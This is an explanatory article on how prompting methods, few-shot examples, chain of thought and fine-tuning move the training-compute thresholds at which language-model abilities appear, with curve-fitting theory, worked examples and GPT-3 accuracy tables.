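# How prompting, few-shot examples and chain of thought move the compute thresholds of language model abilities

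## Accuracy curves, training compute and the evaluator's choices

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word or word fragment. A developer who trains a family of these models with increasing amounts of computation can test them all on the same questions and plot accuracy against training computation. On many tasks, accuracy stays at the level of guessing across a wide range of computation and then climbs. Forecasters care where the climb begins because it marks the scale of model at which an ability appears in tests. That point depends on the task, the model, and whether the evaluator provides solved examples, has the model write out its working, or tests it after further training.

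Three-digit arithmetic was an early and much-discussed case. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected results on a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced suite of more than 200 tests. OpenAI's GPT-3 models, described in 2020, scored close to zero until the version with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), which took about 2 × 10²² arithmetic operations to train. Google's LaMDA models stayed near zero until about 10²³ operations.

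For part of this test, the point at which accuracy starts to climb depends on the prompt. The test is listed as "modified arithmetic" in the paper's appendix, and MERA, a Russian benchmark suite that reuses the task, gives a sample item with five solved lines, such as "102 + 435 -> 538", followed by a sixth sum to complete. The true total is 537, because the arrow means "add, then add one more", and only the solved lines show this rule. Without them, a model that adds perfectly would get every such item wrong, whatever its training compute. BIG-Bench also has a plain "arithmetic" task, which Wei and colleagues list as emerging at about 1 billion parameters, though the two tasks may differ in the difficulty of their sums as well as in the hidden rule. Smaller changes to the prompt can also affect accuracy. MIT CSAIL's *Notes on Teaching GPT-3 Adding Numbers* reports an informal finding that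 GPT-3 did worse when the examples used "+" instead of "plus". On comma-delimited numbers, solved examples alone failed completely, while examples that showed the working did much better.

### Training compute and its axis

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations spent on training a model, in FLOP (floating-point operations). The usual estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the network makes its prediction and about four when the training procedure works out the correction. The largest GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and saw 300 billion tokens, which gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP; Wei and colleagues list 3.14 × 10²³. The rule also turns up a slip in their list, which gives a 52-billion-parameter Anthropic model 2.65 × 10²²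 FLOP, ten times too little by the rule and by the paper's own table of thresholds.

The estimate leaves out the computation that generates synthetic training text. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) uses the same 6ND for training and adds a separate term for this computation. The estimate also leaves out computation at answer time, so a model is at the same point on the axis whether it writes a page of working or answers immediately.

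Because models differ in compute by factors of thousands, the compute axis is logarithmic, with x = log₁₀ C. One unit is a factor of ten, or one order of magnitude, so doubling the compute moves a model 0.3 units to the right. The eight GPT-3 models span a little over three orders of magnitude.

### Two ways to describe the climb

A logistic curve describes the whole path from guessing to mastery:

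A(x) = f + (c − f) / (1 + exp(−(x − m)/w))

The floor f is the accuracy expected from guessing, which is 25% on four-option questions and about zero when the model must produce a number. The ceiling c is the level at which accuracy settles, which can be below 100% if the answer key contains errors or the ability levels off. The midpoint m is the log₁₀ of compute at which accuracy is halfway between f and c. The scale w sets the width of the transition, the range of compute over which accuracy climbs.

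The width of a transition is the distance between the points at 10% and 90% of the climb. The curve reaches 90% when (x − m)/w equals ln 9, about 2.197, and 10% at the same distance below the midpoint, so the width is 2 × ln 9 × w, or about 4.39w. With w = 0.25, the width is 1.1 orders of magnitude, or about a 12.5-fold increase in compute. A logistic curve never reaches its floor, so the onset, the compute at which accuracy first leaves the floor, depends on a chosen cutoff. If the cutoff is 10% of the climb, the onset is at m − 2.2w.

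Real data can leave some of these four numbers uncertain, even when a curve fits well. Some of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning, further training that rewards good answers. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits a sigmoid, the same S-shape, to the pass rate against the logarithm of compute. These fits were more stable than power-law fits, and more stable still without the earliest low-compute points, which are the points needed to locate an onset. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that a sigmoid and a straight line in log compute both fit the observed range well. A straight line has no ceiling, so such data don't determine the ceiling or the width. Extrapolation can also be less accurate than the fit. In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, a model with a logistic link fitted 607 accuracy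 measurements with a typical error under half a percentage point, but it predicted 64.7% for the flagship run, which scored 62.0%.

A hinge is simpler. It is flat up to an elbow e and a straight line of slope s after it:

A(x) = f + s × max(x − e, 0)

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, fitted this hinge shape with pretraining loss on the horizontal axis instead of compute. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. It falls as compute rises, so accuracy starts to rise once the loss drops below the elbow. They chose the hinge because they wanted to find where improvement begins and had little interest in accuracy after that.

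A hinge gives an onset and a slope, but it has no ceiling, so it can't give a 90% mark or a width. Its slope can't substitute for the width, because the steepest slope of a logistic curve with floor f, ceiling c and width w is (c − f)/(4w). A method that raises the ceiling therefore makes the line steeper even if the width stays the same. The elbow is also approximate, since the tangent at the midpoint m of a logistic curve meets the floor at m − 2w, where accuracy has already made 12% of its climb.

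### Elicitation methods and benchmarks

An elicitation method is whatever the evaluator does to draw an answer from a trained model. Direct prompting asks for the answer at once, with no written steps:

```
Add the two numbers and give only the total.
314 plus 162 =
```

Few-shot prompting puts a few solved examples before the question. With a single example, it looks like this:

```
248 plus 517 is 765.
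314 plus 162 is
```

Chain-of-thought prompting gets the model to write intermediate steps before its answer, usually by showing such steps in the examples:

```
248 plus 517: 8+7=15, write 5, carry 1; 4+1+1=6; 2+5=7. Total 765.
314 plus 162:
```

All of these leave the parameters alone. Instruction tuning changes them, by further training on many tasks phrased as instructions, so that the model follows instructions for tasks outside the training mix. One training item pairs an instruction with the desired output:

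```
Reply with the total only: 248 plus 517.
765
```

Task fine-tuning is further training on examples of the very kind of task in the test. Here each line is one training item out of hundreds or thousands, and the evaluator then tests the model with an unfinished line in the same format:

```
248 plus 517 is 765.
903 plus 88 is 991.
```

A few-shot prompt can ask for a direct answer or a chain of thought. In 2022 papers that compared chain of thought with a "standard prompting" baseline, that baseline generally meant solved examples with direct answers.

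Three benchmarks recur in the experiments. GSM8K is a set of multi-step mathematical word problems with numerical answers, so its floor is near zero. MMLU has four-option questions in 57 subjects, from mathematics to history and law, so its floor is 25%. BIG-Bench Hard is a selection of 23 difficult BIG-Bench tasks, whose floors vary. By 2025 leading models had near-perfect scores on many of these tasks (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, 2025), so the benchmark's compute thresholds apply to older models.

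### The 2022 definition of emergence

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a plot, accuracy stays near random up to some scale and then rises well above random. They give no numerical cutoff for "near random". Two of them sorted the BIG-Bench tasks by judgement, and they concede that this standard is potentially subjective. Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, is a borderline case. The largest GPT-3 scored at chance, which is 50%, when given one solved example. It reached about 55% on the development questions when given several, but the gain did not hold on the test set.

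The paper also describes the scale of emergence as "not an immutable property of the ability". Better training data, for example, may lower it. A 62-billion-parameter model from PaLM, a later Google family, beat chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks where the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models did not, although it used less training compute than either. These examples concern how developers build the model. The paper briefly mentions prompting in its suggestions for future work, as a possible way to draw out the same abilities at a smaller scale.

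According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that all-or-nothing scoring produces the sharp jumps and that smoother measures, such as the probability of the right tokens, improve gradually. Wei and colleagues themselves found evidence of this on six BIG-Bench tasks, where the loss on the correct answer was already improving in models whose accuracy had not yet risen. The explanation does not cover every task, since Snell and colleagues still saw a jump on MMLU when they scored by probability. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) reports another argument, that larger models get predictably better at using examples in a prompt, instruction tuning makes them better at following directions, and the apparent new abilities result from the two together. This would mean that a threshold depends on the method as well as the model.

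Wei and colleagues apply the word "emergent" to techniques as well. A technique qualifies if it brings no improvement, or does harm, until models pass some scale; chain-of-thought prompting and instruction tuning both qualified, at around 10²³ FLOP. This is a claim about the difference between two curves:

Δ(x) = A_method(x) − A_baseline(x)

Suppose accuracy on a task starts to rise at 10²⁴ FLOP under direct prompting and at 10²³ under chain of thought. Researchers could describe this result as chain of thought starting to work at 10²³ FLOP, or as chain of thought lowering the task's threshold tenfold. Below 10²³ the technique makes no difference because accuracy is at its floor with either method, but it might help much smaller models on a task with an earlier onset. On eight-digit addition, LaMDA models fine-tuned to write out their working benefited from doing so at only 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP,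 about a thousandth of the 10²³ in the example above. Both the training and the task differ here, so the comparison cannot show which explains the earlier benefit, but it is evidence against a single scale at which written steps start to help.

### What a size ladder can resolve

A size ladder is a set of models from one family that differ mainly in size or training compute. A threshold read off a ladder lies between the last model at the floor and the first one above it. Quoting only the upper model's compute, as is the convention, hides how far apart the two are. The table gives these gaps for some of the thresholds in Wei and colleagues, with ratios calculated from their list of models. Gopher and Chinchilla are DeepMind families.

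| Task and family | Last model near the floor (FLOP) | First model above it (FLOP) | Ratio | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified arithmetic, GPT-3 | 1.20 × 10²² | 2.31 × 10²² | 1.9 | 0.28 |
| Modified arithmetic, LaMDA | 2.30 × 10²² | 1.20 × 10²³ | 5.2 | 0.72 |
| Word in Context, PaLM | 2.90 × 10²³ | 2.53 × 10²⁴ | 8.7 | 0.94 |
| MMLU, GPT-3 | 2.31 × 10²² | 3.14 × 10²³ | 13.6 | 1.13 |
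| MMLU, Gopher | 1.28 × 10²² | 5.46 × 10²³ | 43 | 1.63 |
| MMLU, Chinchilla | 8.47 × 10²¹ | 5.63 × 10²³ | 66 | 1.82 |

The quoted arithmetic thresholds put LaMDA's compute at about five times GPT-3's, but the true ratio could be anything from almost one to ten, because GPT-3's onset lies at or below 2.31 × 10²² FLOP and LaMDA's lies above 2.30 × 10²². It can also be unclear which model size marks the onset. *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* (Wei and Tay, 2022), a summary of the longer paper, describes GPT-3's curve for multi-digit addition as flat from 100 million to 13 billion parameters, whereas the longer paper places the onset of three-digit addition at the 13-billion-parameter model. Both descriptions fit a model that gets a small share of the sums right.

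When only a few models are tested, the width of a threshold is harder to estimate than its onset. A smooth logistic curve with a floor of 0%, a ceiling of 100%, a midpoint at 10²³ FLOP and a width of 1.1 orders of magnitude gives accuracies of 2%, 7% and 88% at the compute of the three largest GPT-3 models, which looks like a jump. With a width of 0.6, the last two accuracies are 1% and 97%, and with a width of 0.2 they are 0% and 100%. An evaluator with a few hundred test questions and an unknown ceiling could hardly tell a width of 0.6 from one of 0.2.

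Scores for suddenness also depend on which models are tested. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes BIG-Bench's "breakthroughness" measure, which divides the total rise in accuracy by the root median square of the changes between neighbouring models. The formula uses compute only to put the models in order. On the 1.1-wide curve, the eight GPT-3 models give a breakthroughness of about 250, while eight models evenly spaced from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP give about 10. Chance in training adds uncertainty. The same paper compares models that learn to count or add from different random seeds, the arbitrary starting points of training, and highlights some seeds with abrupt curves and others with nearly linear ones. Most series of large models have only one training run at each scale, so they can't show this variation.

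Intermediate checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training, provide data points between finished models with little extra compute. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) measures accuracy with two examples in the prompt on 74 BIG-Bench tasks throughout training. It finds that models of different sizes have similar accuracy at the same perplexity, a measure of prediction error on held-out text. On six tasks with sudden gains, accuracy rose steeply once perplexity fell below 8. Snell and colleagues used checkpoints of OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters and likewise found that models of different sizes scored alike at equal pretraining loss. Checkpoints can therefore trace a transition in much finer detail than a handful of finished models can, but they trace it against loss. Converting the transition's width from loss to orders of magnitude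 of training compute also requires fitting loss against compute for that model family.

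## What a change of method can do to a curve: the theory

A new prompt changes a model's accuracy but not its training compute. The improvement can still be expressed in compute. Suppose a model with log₁₀ compute x does as well under a new method as a model with log₁₀ compute x + s(x) does under the old one. Then

A₁(x) = A₀(x + s(x))

where A₀ is the accuracy curve under the old method and A₁ the curve under the new one. The function s(x) is the method's gain at scale x in orders of magnitude, and 10^s(x) is its compute-equivalent gain. Differentiating gives the slope:

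A₁′(x) = A₀′(x + s(x)) × (1 + s′(x))

At the same accuracy, the new curve is 1 + s′(x) times as steep as the old one. If the gain is the same at every scale, s′ is zero and the curve moves left without changing shape. If the gain grows with scale, the curve also gets steeper. If the gain shrinks with scale, the curve gets flatter, and if it shrinks by more than one order of magnitude for each order of magnitude of added compute, larger models score worse than smaller ones.

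### Three worked cases

A baseline with a floor of 0%, a ceiling of 100%, a midpoint of 23.5 and a scale w of 0.4 has a width of 1.76 orders of magnitude.

(a) The method has the same effect as half an order of magnitude more compute everywhere on the curve, so s = 0.5. The midpoint falls to 23.0 and the width stays at 1.76.

(b) The gain is zero up to 22.5, rises linearly to 1 at 23.5, and stays there. Between those points, x + s(x) equals 2x − 22.5, which reaches the old midpoint of 23.5 when x is 23.0. The slope doubles, so the width halves to 0.88.

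(c) The method raises only the ceiling, from 50% to 80%, with the same midpoint and w as before.

| Curve | 10% of climb | Midpoint | 90% of climb | Width | Steepest slope (points per order) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, ceiling 100% | 22.62 | 23.50 | 24.38 | 1.76 | 62.5 |
| (a) Constant gain of 0.5 | 22.12 | 23.00 | 23.88 | 1.76 | 62.5 |
| (b) Gain rising from 0 to 1 | 22.56 | 23.00 | 23.44 | 0.88 | 125 |
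| (c) Before, ceiling 50% | 22.62 | 23.50 | 24.38 | 1.76 | 31.25 |
| (c) After, ceiling 80% | 22.62 | 23.50 | 24.38 | 1.76 | 50 |

An evaluator with a single model at 10²³ FLOP could not tell (a) from (b), because accuracy there is 50% in both. But the constant gain lowers the compute at onset by half an order of magnitude, while the rising gain hardly changes it.

Case (c) can be mistaken for a shift. The old curve reaches 40% accuracy at 24.05, after 80% of its climb, and the new curve reaches it at 23.5, after half of its climb. The compute needed for 40% therefore falls by 0.55 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 3.6, although neither the midpoint nor the width has changed. The reduction is 0.22 orders at 10% accuracy and 0.78 at 45%. Above 50% it is undefined, because the old method can't reach that accuracy with any amount of compute. So the compute-equivalent gain of a method that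 raises the ceiling depends heavily on the accuracy at which the researcher measures it.

Gains are also hard to see where the baseline is near its floor. With the constant gain of case (a), a model at 10²¹ FLOP improves by half a percentage point, which few tests could detect. The improvement is 5 points at 10²² and 30 at 10^23.25, but by 10²⁵ it is back under 2 points because both curves are near the ceiling. On a plot, this method would seem to start working at around 10²² FLOP. Wei and colleagues would call it emergent, even though it is worth the same amount of compute at every scale. A constant positive gain can't explain their data on instruction tuning, however, which made the smaller LaMDA models worse. There the gain must have been negative for small models and grown with scale.

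### Choosing the best method at each scale

Evaluators who want to know what a model can do often try several methods and report the highest score. The resulting curve has a corner wherever the best method changes, even if each method's own curve is smooth.

Suppose direct prompting has a ceiling of 50%, a midpoint of 23.5 and w = 0.4, while chain of thought has a ceiling of 80%, a midpoint of 23.8 and w = 0.2. Direct prompting scores higher until 23.71, where both score about 31.5%. There the direct curve is rising by 29 points per order of magnitude and the chain-of-thought curve by 96, so the slope of the best-score curve more than triples at once. Because s is zero where the curves meet, the ratio of the slopes is exactly 1 + s′.

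Someone fitting a hinge to the best scores might put the elbow near 23.71. That elbow only marks where one method overtakes the other. Both abilities were already improving, and nothing changes inside the models at that scale.

### When written steps start to pay

Why might chain of thought lose to direct prompting in small models and win in large ones? A simple model of errors gives one answer. If a solution takes k steps, the model gets each step right with probability q, the errors are independent and every step matters, then the whole solution is right with probability

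q^k

Writing out k steps improves accuracy when q^k exceeds the accuracy d of a direct answer, that is, when the reliability q of each step exceeds d^(1/k). With five steps and a direct accuracy of 10%, q must exceed 0.1^(1/5), or about 0.63.

| Reliability of each step, q | Accuracy with five steps, q⁵ | Difference from direct accuracy of 10% (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3.1% | −6.9 |
| 0.55 | 5.0% | −5.0 |
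| 0.60 | 7.8% | −2.2 |
| 0.65 | 11.6% | +1.6 |
| 0.70 | 16.8% | +6.8 |
| 0.75 | 23.7% | +13.7 |
| 0.80 | 32.8% | +22.8 |
| 0.85 | 44.4% | +34.4 |
| 0.90 | 59.0% | +49.0 |
| 0.95 | 77.4% | +67.4 |

A model that gets half its steps right loses two-thirds of its accuracy by writing them out. The accuracy per step at which written steps break even rises with the length of the problem, from 0.32 for two steps to 0.79 for ten. In practice, direct accuracy also improves with scale, which raises the break-even point. Once direct accuracy reaches 30%, the break-even point for five steps is 0.79.

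If q follows a logistic curve from 0 to 1 with a midpoint of 23.5 and w = 0.4, five-step accuracy is 3% at 23.5, 10% at 23.71 and 50% at 24.26. The width of the transition is 1.33 orders of magnitude, against 1.76 for a single step. Longer chains move the midpoint further right but barely narrow the transition any more, because the width can't fall below about 1.23 however many steps there are. Compounding errors can therefore explain a late onset much better than they can explain a very narrow transition.

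The assumptions are crude. Models sometimes correct a mistake or reach the right answer through wrong steps, and both raise accuracy above q^k. A misunderstanding at the start can also make every later step wrong, so the steps are not independent. Even with these complications, written steps should need some minimum reliability, and this minimum should rise with the number of steps.

### What a transformer can compute with and without written steps

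The q^k model takes the direct accuracy as given. Other theory concerns whether a model can answer directly at all. Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that pass every token through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, attention lets a token draw on information from other tokens. If a model answers immediately, the number of layers limits how many operations it can perform in sequence. Writing intermediate tokens allows more, because each one is fed back as input for another pass through the whole stack.

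*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys results that make this precise by comparing transformers with circuits of logic gates. The class AC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates. TC⁰ adds gates that take a majority vote. The depth of these circuits, like that of a given transformer, does not grow with the length of the input.

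The results depend on assumptions about precision, the number of bits the network uses for each number. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, fix the precision and round after every addition, as real hardware does. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, let the precision grow with the logarithm of the input length. For their positive results, they also idealise attention so that it spreads its weight equally over the tokens it selects, stop each position from attending to itself, and slightly generalise the usual normalisation of the network's internal values.

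| Written steps for an input of length n | What a fixed-depth transformer can compute | Main assumptions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing outside AC⁰ | Fixed precision | Li and colleagues |
| None | Nothing outside TC⁰ | Precision grows as log n | Kolaitis and Sengupta |
| About log n | Still nothing outside AC⁰ or TC⁰ | Fixed or log n precision respectively | Kolaitis and Sengupta |
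| About n | Every task that a machine with finitely many states can do in one pass | Log n precision and the idealised architecture | Merrill and Sabharwal |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time | Log n precision and the idealised architecture | Merrill and Sabharwal |
| T, for any polynomial T | Any problem solvable by circuits with T gates | Fixed precision; parameters may differ for each input length | Li and colleagues |

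In the proof of the last result, the transformer evaluates a circuit of any depth by computing one gate per step. At each step it looks up the gate's two inputs among the tokens already written, computes the gate's output and writes it down for later steps to use.

A very short chain adds little because a circuit could try every possible chain in parallel. There are 2^T possible chains of T binary tokens. If T grows only as log n, this number grows as a power of n, so a polynomial-size circuit can try them all. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) confirms that chains of this length stay within TC⁰, which tightens an earlier bound by Merrill and Sabharwal.

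Li and colleagues also trained transformers from scratch on tasks where the theory predicts a gap, including composing a long sequence of rearrangements of five objects. Each result depends on the one before, and no known method reduces the sequence to a fixed number of parallel stages. Accuracy was mostly around 20% without written steps, about the rate expected from guessing among five answers, but high with them. Because training on written steps also gives a model more labels, the researchers ran a control in which models received the partial results as training targets but could not write them down and read them back. Accuracy in the control stayed near the guessing rate on this task, although shallow models in the same condition did well at moderate lengths on adding numbers modulo 7, which parallel circuits can do. This suggests that the improvement on the serial task came from the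 extra computation rather than the extra labels alone.

None of these theorems gives a threshold in FLOP, and it is unclear how far they apply to the curves of real models. They concern inputs of unlimited length, so a network of fixed depth may still solve every instance short enough to appear in a benchmark. Several rest on unproved conjectures, such as the claim that TC⁰ does not contain every problem that logarithmic-depth circuits can solve. The theorems also show that suitable parameters exist, but not that training finds them. Kolaitis and Sengupta call the link to the behaviour of trained models a central challenge for the field.

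Wei and colleagues suggested that, without written steps, a model might need at least about l layers to do a task with l sequential steps. That is too pessimistic for some tasks. According to *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, transformers can decide whether a path connects two points in a directed network even if their depth grows only with the logarithm of the input length, so doubling the input requires a fixed number of extra layers. Widening the layers is a poor substitute, because the width would probably have to grow faster than any polynomial in the input length. The compute threshold for a serial task under direct prompting may therefore depend on how a developer divides compute between depth and width, which a single compute axis doesn't show.

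### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo also rely on the formula q^k when they argue, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that all-or-nothing scoring produces the sudden jumps. Quanta Magazine reports that in their work on addition, larger models predicted increasingly correct sequences of digits. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) describes the same effect as a score of the form xⁿ measured at a few widely spaced scales.

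If q in the earlier logistic curve is the share of digits a model gets right, and lucky guesses are ignored, models at 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP get 22%, 78% and 98% of digits right. They get 0%, 28% and 89% of five-digit answers entirely right. All-or-nothing scoring therefore makes the smallest model look incapable, although it gets more than a fifth of its digits right. But the width falls only from 1.76 to 1.33, so under these assumptions all-or-nothing scoring mainly delays the visible climb. The climb would look instantaneous only if the tested models were also far apart in compute.

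Wei and colleagues object that abilities also emerge on classification tasks, which have no long answer to get wrong, and that strict scoring of final answers doesn't explain why intermediate steps become good. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) argues that smooth scores can be misleading on multiple-choice questions, and still finds a tipping point on MMLU with continuous metrics. One example of such a score is the Brier score, the squared distance between a model's probabilities and the correct answer. Suppose the four options are correct equally often. A model that is always certain of option A averages a Brier score of 1.5, and one that gives each option 25% scores 0.75. The second score is much better, although neither model has learned anything about the questions.

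*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) questions the statistical part of the argument. Schaeffer and colleagues counted how many combinations of task, metric and model family in BIG-Bench had an emergence score above a cutoff. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get an emergence score of 8.5, below that cutoff, despite the 70-point rise between the last two models.

The choice of score matters less for comparing methods than for measuring widths. If a new score is an increasing function g of the old one, then g(A₁(x)) = g(A₀(x + s(x))), and the gain s(x) is unchanged. Marking whole answers instead of digits changes the width of both curves but not the horizontal distance between them. This holds only if the same g applies under both methods, which is doubtful when one method changes the kinds of mistakes a model makes.

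### Random variation between training runs

A curve can also change when the test, the prompt and the score stay fixed. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia, a suite of open models with saved checkpoints, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each size had ten training runs with different random seeds. For each task, they used one fixed prompt and looked for the checkpoint at which the correct next token first became the model's top prediction. In one task, the prompt contained a string of tokens and then repeated it without the last token, which the model had to supply.

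The point of emergence varied from seed to seed. At the smaller sizes, some runs never learned the copying task, while all ten runs succeeded at 160 million and at 410 million parameters. Larger models learned the task in fewer training steps on average, but this doesn't necessarily mean less compute, because each step takes about 29 times as much compute for a 410-million-parameter model as for a 14-million-parameter one. At a fixed size, compute is proportional to steps. If one run learned the task at step 20,000 and another at step 60,000, their onsets would be 0.48 orders of magnitude apart in compute, even with the same architecture and prompt.

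Within a run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. Late in training these are 1,000 steps apart, which at step 20,000 is only 0.02 orders of magnitude. All-or-nothing scoring can't explain the jump, because this probability is a continuous measure. The jump coincided with a change in attention. When the researchers copied the attention patterns of 16 attention heads (the separate attention units within a layer) from the later checkpoint into the earlier one, most of the missing performance appeared. This suggests that much of the remaining machinery was in place before the model could do the task, though it isn't elicitation, because the copied patterns came from a model with more training.

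Models also began to succeed on different prompts for the same task at different times. A benchmark averages over many questions, so its accuracy can climb gradually even if the model learns each one suddenly. If every question flipped instantly from wrong to right, the width of the benchmark's transition would be the distance between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the questions' onsets. The same arithmetic applies to an average over training runs. Baherwani and colleagues studied small models and elementary tasks, and they leave open whether the findings extend to larger models and harder abilities.

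*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* shows how a gradual change in the odds of success can produce a jump in performance. The researchers trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit sums, using hundreds of random seeds at each model size. At many sizes, the runs split into a successful cluster and a failing one. As models grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success, while the share of runs above 20% accuracy mostly rose gradually. The clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact matching with a continuous measure based on the worst-predicted token. Successful runs did first appear abruptly, when the network reached three layers, or two attention heads per layer, but a typical run succeeded only at larger sizes.

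In the same paper, the researchers repeated the exercise on MMLU with Qwen2.5, a family of open models. To imitate separate training runs with less compute, they randomly reset the model's final layers 80 times and trained each copy on news text with 10% MMLU questions mixed in. Some copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored near 0% because they failed to produce a valid option, while others scored 25% or more. Every copy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around the guessing level or better. The randomness in scores here came largely from whether the model had learned to answer in the required format.

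This variation matters less when comparing prompts than when comparing model families, because the evaluator can test the same trained weights under both prompts. Further training, however, adds its own randomness.

### Three readings and what they predict

If few-shot examples, chain of thought and fine-tuning each improve a model's score, they may be uncovering an ability that a poor prompt had hidden. Bad methods would then lag by different amounts, but good ones should converge on a single curve, with the same onset, width and ceiling. Once evaluators had found two or three good methods, another would add almost nothing. The width of the shared curve would be a property of the model family and the task, so evaluators could quote it without naming the method.

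The results on serial computation support another reading, in which written steps let a model compute something it could not compute in one pass. If so, more training compute would not close the gap between direct answers and chain of thought, and the two curves would keep different ceilings, as in case (c). The gap should be largest on tasks with many dependent steps and small on factual recall. Fine-tuning a model to answer directly should not close the gap either, since the model would still have only one pass through its layers.

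Width may also be a property of the model and method together. Two competent methods could reach the same ceiling over different ranges of compute, as in cases (a) and (b), without either being a degraded version of the other. Better elicitation would then produce more curves without converging on a single one, and a width would be incomplete without its method, just as a boiling point is incomplete without a pressure.

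These readings can hold for different tasks, and a single task may mix them. The first fits a model that knows the answer but prints it in the wrong format, and the second fits a model tracking a long series of rearrangements. The claim of convergence is testable only if researchers name the good methods before seeing the curves. Otherwise, anyone can defend it by calling every method that lags a bad one.

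A delay can look like a lower ceiling if the largest model tested is too small. In case (a), the two methods score 50% and 78% at 10^23.5 FLOP. If the tested models stop there, the plot looks much like one with ceilings of 50% and 80%. To see that the slower method catches up, the evaluator needs models out to about 10²⁵ FLOP, where the two curves are within 2 points of each other.

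## Experiments with few-shot examples

GPT-3 made few-shot prompting popular. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested eight sizes of the model in three settings. Zero-shot prompting gives the model only a question or an instruction in ordinary language. One-shot prompting adds one solved example, and few-shot prompting adds as many as fit into the model's input limit of 2,048 tokens, typically 10 to 100. The researchers called a model's use of these instructions and examples in-context learning.

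### GPT-3 with zero, one and several examples

The table gives percentage accuracy on two of their tasks. In two-digit addition, the model answers questions such as "What is 48 plus 76?" In symbol insertion, the model has to recover a word that has a random punctuation mark or space between each pair of letters. The compute figures come from the 6ND rule.

| Parameters | Compute (FLOP) | Addition, no example | Addition, 1 example | Addition, 50 examples | Symbols, no example | Symbols, 1 example | Symbols, 100 examples |
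|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.3 × 10²⁰ | 0.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| 350 million | 6.3 × 10²⁰ | 0.7 | 0.6 | 4.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 760 million | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 0.7 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| 1.3 billion | 2.3 × 10²¹ | 0.9 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 4.2 |
| 2.7 billion | 4.9 × 10²¹ | 1.1 | 12.1 | 8.9 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 6.6 |
| 6.7 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 2.5 | 19.6 | 11.9 | 0.4 | 3.5 | 11.0 |
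| 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | 15.4 | 73.0 | 55.5 | 0.9 | 6.6 | 27.3 |
| 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | 76.9 | 99.6 | 100.0 | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |

Accuracy on addition first passes 10% at 2.7 billion parameters with one example and at 13 billion with none. Given the gaps between neighbouring models, the example lowered the compute needed to reach 10% accuracy by a factor of somewhere between 2.5 and 10.

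The widths are much less certain. If all three addition curves run from 0% to 100%, the zero-shot transition is more than 1.1 orders of magnitude wide, because the largest model is still short of 90%. The one-shot transition is between 0.7 and 2.1 orders wide, and the few-shot transition between 0.3 and 1.8. The data show that examples moved the transition, but because these ranges overlap, we can't tell whether examples also narrowed it.

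Brown and colleagues reported that the gap between the settings often grows with model size, "perhaps suggesting that larger models are more proficient meta-learners", meaning better at picking up a task from the prompt. A growing gap in percentage points is weak evidence of that, because a constant compute-equivalent gain also widens the gap in the lower half of the curve. The horizontal distance between the curves is a better guide. On symbol insertion, the 13-billion-parameter model scores 6.62% with one example and the 2.7-billion-parameter model scores 6.61% with 100, so the extra 99 examples were equivalent to about 4.8 times the training compute at 13 billion parameters. The same comparison gives between 3.6 and 7.7 times at 2.7 billion parameters and between 5.2 and 8.8 times at 6.7 billion. Across these three sizes, the accuracy gap quadruples from 5 to 21 percentage points, while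 the compute gain hardly changes.

The gain from extra examples grew with model size up to a few billion parameters. At 760 million parameters, the extra examples were worth at most 2.2 times the compute. At 175 billion, the data barely constrain the gain, because the one-shot score of 45.4% falls between the few-shot scores of the two largest models, which are far apart. Beyond a few billion parameters, the widening gap between one-shot and few-shot scores on this task may come more from the shape of the curve than from larger models making better use of examples.

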